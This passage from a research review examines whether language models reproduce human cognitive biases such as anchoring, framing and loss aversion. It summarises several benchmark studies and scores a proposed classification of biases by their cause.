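Researchers could test whether mentions of hunger affect a model's judgment by asking it to assess a grant application, noting in passing that the committee had worked since breakfast without food or had just finished lunch. A parole case would be a poor choice because the Israeli study of parole judges is so well known. People would need to judge the same applications too, since hunger's effect on human judgment is doubtful.

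### Physical knowledge learned from text

A model can learn what physical things are like without having a body. Barenholtz describes earlier work by Grand and colleagues, who used word vectors to recover people's ratings of size, danger and temperature. They drew a line between the vectors of opposites, such as "small" and "large", and looked at where other words fell along it. The method works because people write about elephants and mice in ways that reflect their sizes, even when they don't mention size.

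Text can also contain physical facts that almost nobody states. In Barenholtz's experiments, word vectors for place names accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. British spellings, for instance, were associated with places further east. The language model Llama-2-7B accounted for about 87 per cent, but most of its advantage came from identifying which country a place was in. Its predictions of where places lay within a country were much less accurate.

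Movement may be harder to learn from text than size or temperature. Recipe writers tell readers to knead dough until it is smooth, but seldom how hard to press, because readers find that out with their hands. It could also be hard to learn from text how hunger affects decisions, because people who write about their decisions seldom mention that they were hungry.

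## How well the sorting predicts across many biases

One bias can fit the sorting by chance, so the sorting needs to be tested on many. Several teams have built large sets of tests, mostly from business decisions and textbook puzzles. These sets can show whether associative biases are common in models and whether biases attributed to a fear of loss are rare, but they don't test the bodily class, because none includes an effect of mood, hunger or fatigue.

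### Thirty biases in twenty models

For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues chose 30 biases that often come up in writing about management. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a decision that differ only in the part meant to cause it. In the anchoring pair, a manager decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a service. One version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than a given percentage, such as 87 per cent. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 business scenarios, which produced 30,000 tests.

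The tests covered twenty models, none newer than 2024. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating a bias in the same direction as in humans. Framing averaged 0.41, anchoring 0.39 and loss aversion 0.33. The sorting predicts a much wider gap between anchoring and loss aversion. But loss aversion scores varied widely between models, from about zero in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.73 in one version of WizardLM-2.

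The models showed strong reversals of status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and of the disposition effect, in which investors sell what has gained and keep what has lost. In both cases, their answers favored change.

Comparisons between these scores are rough because the usual formula divides the shift by the larger of the two answers. On a seven-point scale, a shift from 1 to 2 gets a score of 0.5, but a shift from 6 to 7 gets 0.14.

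### Did newer models reverse the biases?

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, five of these tests for each of six biases. The average shift, as a fraction of the answer scale, was +0.16 for anchoring, but −0.34 for framing and −0.59 for loss aversion, the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected for these biases.

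The scoring may be a simpler explanation. In its usual form, Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the answer to the biased version from the answer to the neutral one. Kraishan's formula subtracts in the opposite order, and both multiply the result by a direction parameter from the same dataset. Unless Kraishan also reversed that parameter, most signs would be reversed. Anchoring could be an exception, because the original formula also allows scoring by distance from a chosen value, such as the anchor. That would explain why only anchoring matched the human direction.

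The size of a shift doesn't depend on its sign. Framing moved answers about twice as far as anchoring did. Escalation of commitment, a form of the sunk-cost fallacy, moved them by only 0.07. Loss aversion is harder to judge because its five tests disagreed so much that the confidence interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03.

### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper and colleagues tested more models, 45 in total, on fewer biases. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios, filled in each one 25 different ways, and wrote every prompt at five levels of detail. The models gave almost 2.9 million answers. The percentages below are averages over the five levels of detail.

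| Bias | Biased answers | Example of a biased answer |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 53% | Guessing that the smartly dressed person is the therapist and not the electrician |
| Framing | 47% | Preferring a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% mortality rate |
| Overattribution | 43% | Rejecting an irritable job candidate without asking if something is wrong |
| Prospect theory | 40% | Taking 100 coins over an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50 |
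| Interpretation | 39% | Deciding that laughter in a room is a good or bad sign |
| Anchoring | 37% | Putting Florida's population in the hundreds of thousands after reading that 130,000 people used its interstates |
| Availability | 17% | Driving instead of flying because of a friend's story about an emergency landing |
| Confirmation | 12% | Asking for flu medicine although the doctor sees signs of strep |

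This order doesn't match the sorting. Availability bias is about what comes to mind and confirmation bias is about what fits existing beliefs, yet these two were the rarest. The prospect theory questions, which are meant to measure the fear of loss, produced biased answers slightly more often than the anchoring questions.

Some of the questions, though, measure something other than the intended bias. The gamble in the table is worth 150 coins on average, but refusing it is weak evidence of loss aversion. If value is proportional to coins, the gamble is worth 160 − 10λ, so only someone with a λ above 6 would prefer the certain 100. A model that refuses is more likely to be avoiding risk in general. In the representativeness example, clothes are real evidence of someone's job, so guessing from them may be sensible. Knipper and colleagues also report no human answers to the same questions, and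 they count an irrelevant answer as resistance to bias.

Results varied more between models than between biases. On framing, the share of answers without the bias ranged from 13 per cent for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to 94 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Knowing which model is being tested therefore helps more in predicting a framing effect than knowing what causes framing in people.

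### Families of bias inside a model

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted biases into four families by mechanism: errors of judgment, effects of how information is presented, social beliefs, and response habits that come from training. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their judgment questions come from the 30,000 tests above, so the results on those questions aren't independent evidence.

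The social questions are more useful here. Like the earlier question about booking an Uber, they leave out the information needed to answer. The models correctly declined to choose 83 to 91 per cent of the time and showed almost no overall bias towards stereotypes. Safety training probably targets such questions, whereas few developers would worry about a model guessing that a photographer wears baggy shirts.

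The team also tried to reduce each family of biases by steering. A direction found for one family worked almost as well on the others, and even random directions reduced the bias nearly as much. If the families were separate inside the model, each direction should work best on its own family, so the experiment gives little reason to think that models organise biases by mechanism.

### Preferences and beliefs

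In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead separated preferences from beliefs. They asked twelve models sixteen questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how likely something is. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human error), or neither.

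Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 mostly gave the human answer to one of six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two of ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. All these trends were statistically significant except the effect of model size on human-like preferences.

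The table gives the percentage of human-like answers from the four largest models for half of the questions.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gains and losses from a changed starting point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (impatience that fades when both rewards are distant) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
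| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |
| Overprecision (too much certainty in an estimate) | 49 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple split between associative and affective biases doesn't easily explain these results. The conjunction fallacy was absent from all four of the largest models, although biases carried by word associations should persist or grow with size, because larger models learn the regularities of text better. All four models showed ambiguity aversion, which the classification attributes to unease. Anchoring and loss aversion were about equally common, averaging 39 per cent each across the four models.

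Large models may still learn the associations but calculate the right answer anyway. If so, the sorting would be a theory of what models learn, but it would no longer predict what they answer.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings may teach models human preferences, while more data and computing power may help them work out correct probabilities. The models may also have seen the questions in training, since most of them are famous. The second row of the table comes from a problem in which a person first receives $1,000, then chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other version, the person receives $2,000, then chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions lead to the same final amounts, and both were in the same prompt, so a model could have compared them. Three models still took the certain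 gain and gambled on the loss every time, possibly because they were reproducing a published result.

Another of the team's experiments supports this suspicion. The researchers gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers to three questions about prospect theory fell by about 29 percentage points, and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20. Obedience can't explain this change, as it might explain the result of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment, because the models were told to avoid these mistakes. Bini and colleagues attribute the change to information overload, but a detailed guide to making rational choices did not have the same effect.

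All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and nobody seems to have asked current ones the same sixteen questions. The closest evidence is mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had six models answer as particular people, which should encourage human errors. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced eleven of sixteen human effects. The other five models reproduced between five and seven, and all five showed the sunk-cost effect in reverse.

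*Just Be Human* (2026) tested ChatGPT 6 Astra, Claude 5.0 Opus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on bias tasks to see whether their answers could reveal that they were machines. In 90 per cent of first attempts at one task, Gemini discussed the dilemma without answering it. The experimenters kept asking until they had 200 direct answers, which may not be typical of what Gemini would tell a user.

### Errors that appeared and then vanished

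Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tracked one kind of error through several generations of models. They used 150 new puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. They also asked 50 questions that rest on a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills.

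The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting but wrong answer to 87 per cent of the puzzles. ChatGPT answered 79.5 per cent of all 200 items correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97 per cent. So successive models can be too weak to make a human error, then make it more and more often, then mostly stop. A prediction based only on what causes the error in people does not account for these changes.

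GPT-3 had learned every fact it needed to spot the false assumptions in the questions, yet it accepted 72 per cent of them. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the training text contained few examples of answers that challenge the question, because people rarely respond that way. GPT-3 did better when the prompt began with examples of correct answers, and with 45 examples it did about as well as ChatGPT.

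### Scoring the classification

The scores below are judgments made for this report from all the evidence so far, and no published study has scored the biases this way. A row is a hit if the best evidence fits the prediction, a miss if the best evidence contradicts it, and undecided if results conflict, the tests are weak, or nobody has run one. Asterisks mark disputed causes, as before.

| Bias | Prediction | What models did | Score |
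|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring* | Clear | Most moved towards the number; strong models barely did on facts they probably knew | Hit |
| Conjunction fallacy | Clear | ChatGPT committed it on a new problem; four larger models never did on an old one | Undecided |
| Belief bias | Clear | Appeared in most of the instruction-trained models tested, all now old | Hit |
| Stereotyping | Clear | Common for clothes and jobs, where it may be sensible; rare for social groups | Undecided |
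| Attribute framing | Clear | Ratings and advice changed with the wording | Hit |
| Overconfidence | Clear | Strong in one large model, mixed in another, absent in two | Undecided |
| Risky-choice framing* | Weak or absent | About human size or larger in six conversational models; near zero in some reasoning models | Miss |
| Loss aversion* | Weak or absent | λ close to 1 in most recent models | Hit |
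| Endowment effect* | Weak or absent | Strongly reversed: models offered to pay more than they would sell for | Undecided |
| Sunk-cost fallacy* | Weak or absent | Near zero in two tests, reversed in a third | Hit |
| Ambiguity aversion* | Weak or absent | Nearly all chose the known odds nearly every time | Miss |
| Mood effects on risk | Weak or absent | Strong when the prompt asked for the emotion; no stable average effect otherwise | Undecided |
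| Acute stress effects on risk* | Weak or absent | No test | Undecided |
| Hunger or fatigue effects* | Absent | No good test | Undecided |

That makes five hits, two misses and seven undecided. Other judges could reasonably score some rows differently. Loss aversion counts as a hit because direct measurements of λ are better evidence than the large sets of tests, where refusing a gamble may show only caution. The endowment effect would be a hit if a reversed bias counted as an absent one, but the factor was predicted to hardly change the answer, and it changed the answer a great deal.

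How each disputed bias is scored also depends on which of its two causes comes first. If all of them were sorted by their second cause, the sorting would predict a clear effect for four of them, making risky-choice framing and ambiguity aversion hits and the sunk-cost fallacy and the endowment effect misses. Loss aversion would become undecided, because its second explanation is that the bets produce it, which leaves no bias for a model to inherit. The totals would still be five hits, two misses and seven undecided, but with different biases in each group.

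A supporter or a critic of the sorting could change its score by reclassifying only the disputed biases that suit them. Reclassifying only the two misses gives seven hits and no misses, while reclassifying only loss aversion, the endowment effect and sunk costs gives three hits and four misses. Only the rows without an asterisk avoid this problem, and just two of them have a result. The sorting predicted a clear bias in both, so no undisputed row yet tests its more interesting claim, that biases caused by feelings will be weak.

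### Do other rules predict better?

Seven rows have a definite result. Models showed the human bias in five (anchoring, belief bias, both kinds of framing, and ambiguity aversion) and little of it in two (loss aversion and sunk costs). The table compares the sorting, with its original causes, against four rival rules and against predicting that models have every bias.

| Rule | Correct out of 7 | Wrong about |
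|---|---|---|
| Models show every bias | 5 | Loss aversion, sunk costs |
| The sorting by cause | 5 | Risky-choice framing, ambiguity aversion |
| Models show a bias if it leaves a strong trace in text | 5 | Loss aversion, sunk costs |
| Models show biases of preference but not of belief | 3 | Anchoring, belief bias, loss aversion, sunk costs |
| Models show a bias if the question has no answer they can check | 6 | Belief bias |
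| Models show a bias if they lack the relevant fact | 4 | Belief bias, both kinds of framing |

The rule about text is mostly guesswork because nobody has measured how strong a trace each bias leaves in writing. The table assumes a strong trace for all seven kinds of behaviour because people write about all of them, so the rule simply predicts that models will show every bias. Counting the relevant passages in a public training set could make the rule a real alternative.

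The division into preferences and beliefs is the worst predictor here, partly because newer models show so little loss aversion. The rule about knowledge works well for anchoring, where a model relies less on the anchor number if it can already answer the question. The rule fails for framing, since a model told that 70 of 100 patients improved can work out that 30 did not. GPT-3's answers about whales also count against the rule.

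The rule about checkable answers predicts best. A model can calculate the expected value of a small coin toss, and in the best-controlled test of sunk costs, models were told that the project was a poor prospect. But no calculation can determine how to rate a medicine, or which urn to choose when both offer the same prize. Anchoring fits if the rule applies to each question separately, because models anchor on quantities they can't determine and hardly at all on facts they know. The rule would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro compared gambles consistently but changed its medical and financial advice when the wording changed.

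However, the rule can only apply to models that can do the checking. GPT-3 gave tempting but wrong answers to puzzles that needed only simple arithmetic. The rule's one failure, belief bias, was found in models of about the same age, so the rule might not fail in a test on current models.

Seven rows are far too few to establish any of this. Random guessing would get at least six of seven right about 6 per cent of the time, and at least one of five random rules would do so about 28 per cent of the time. The rows also aren't independent, since loss aversion may partly explain the sunk cost effect. The rival rules' predictions, unlike those of the sorting, were chosen after the results were known.

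A better test would measure one bias with two questions, one with a checkable answer and one without. For framing, a model could rate a medicine described by either its successes or its failures, and also choose between a surgeon with 83 per cent success and one with 11 per cent mortality. The second question has a right answer, because 11 per cent mortality means 89 per cent survival. The bias presumably has the same cause in people in both questions, so the sorting predicts a similar effect in both. If having a checkable answer is what matters instead, the framing should sway a strong model's rating of the medicine, but the model should still choose the right surgeon.
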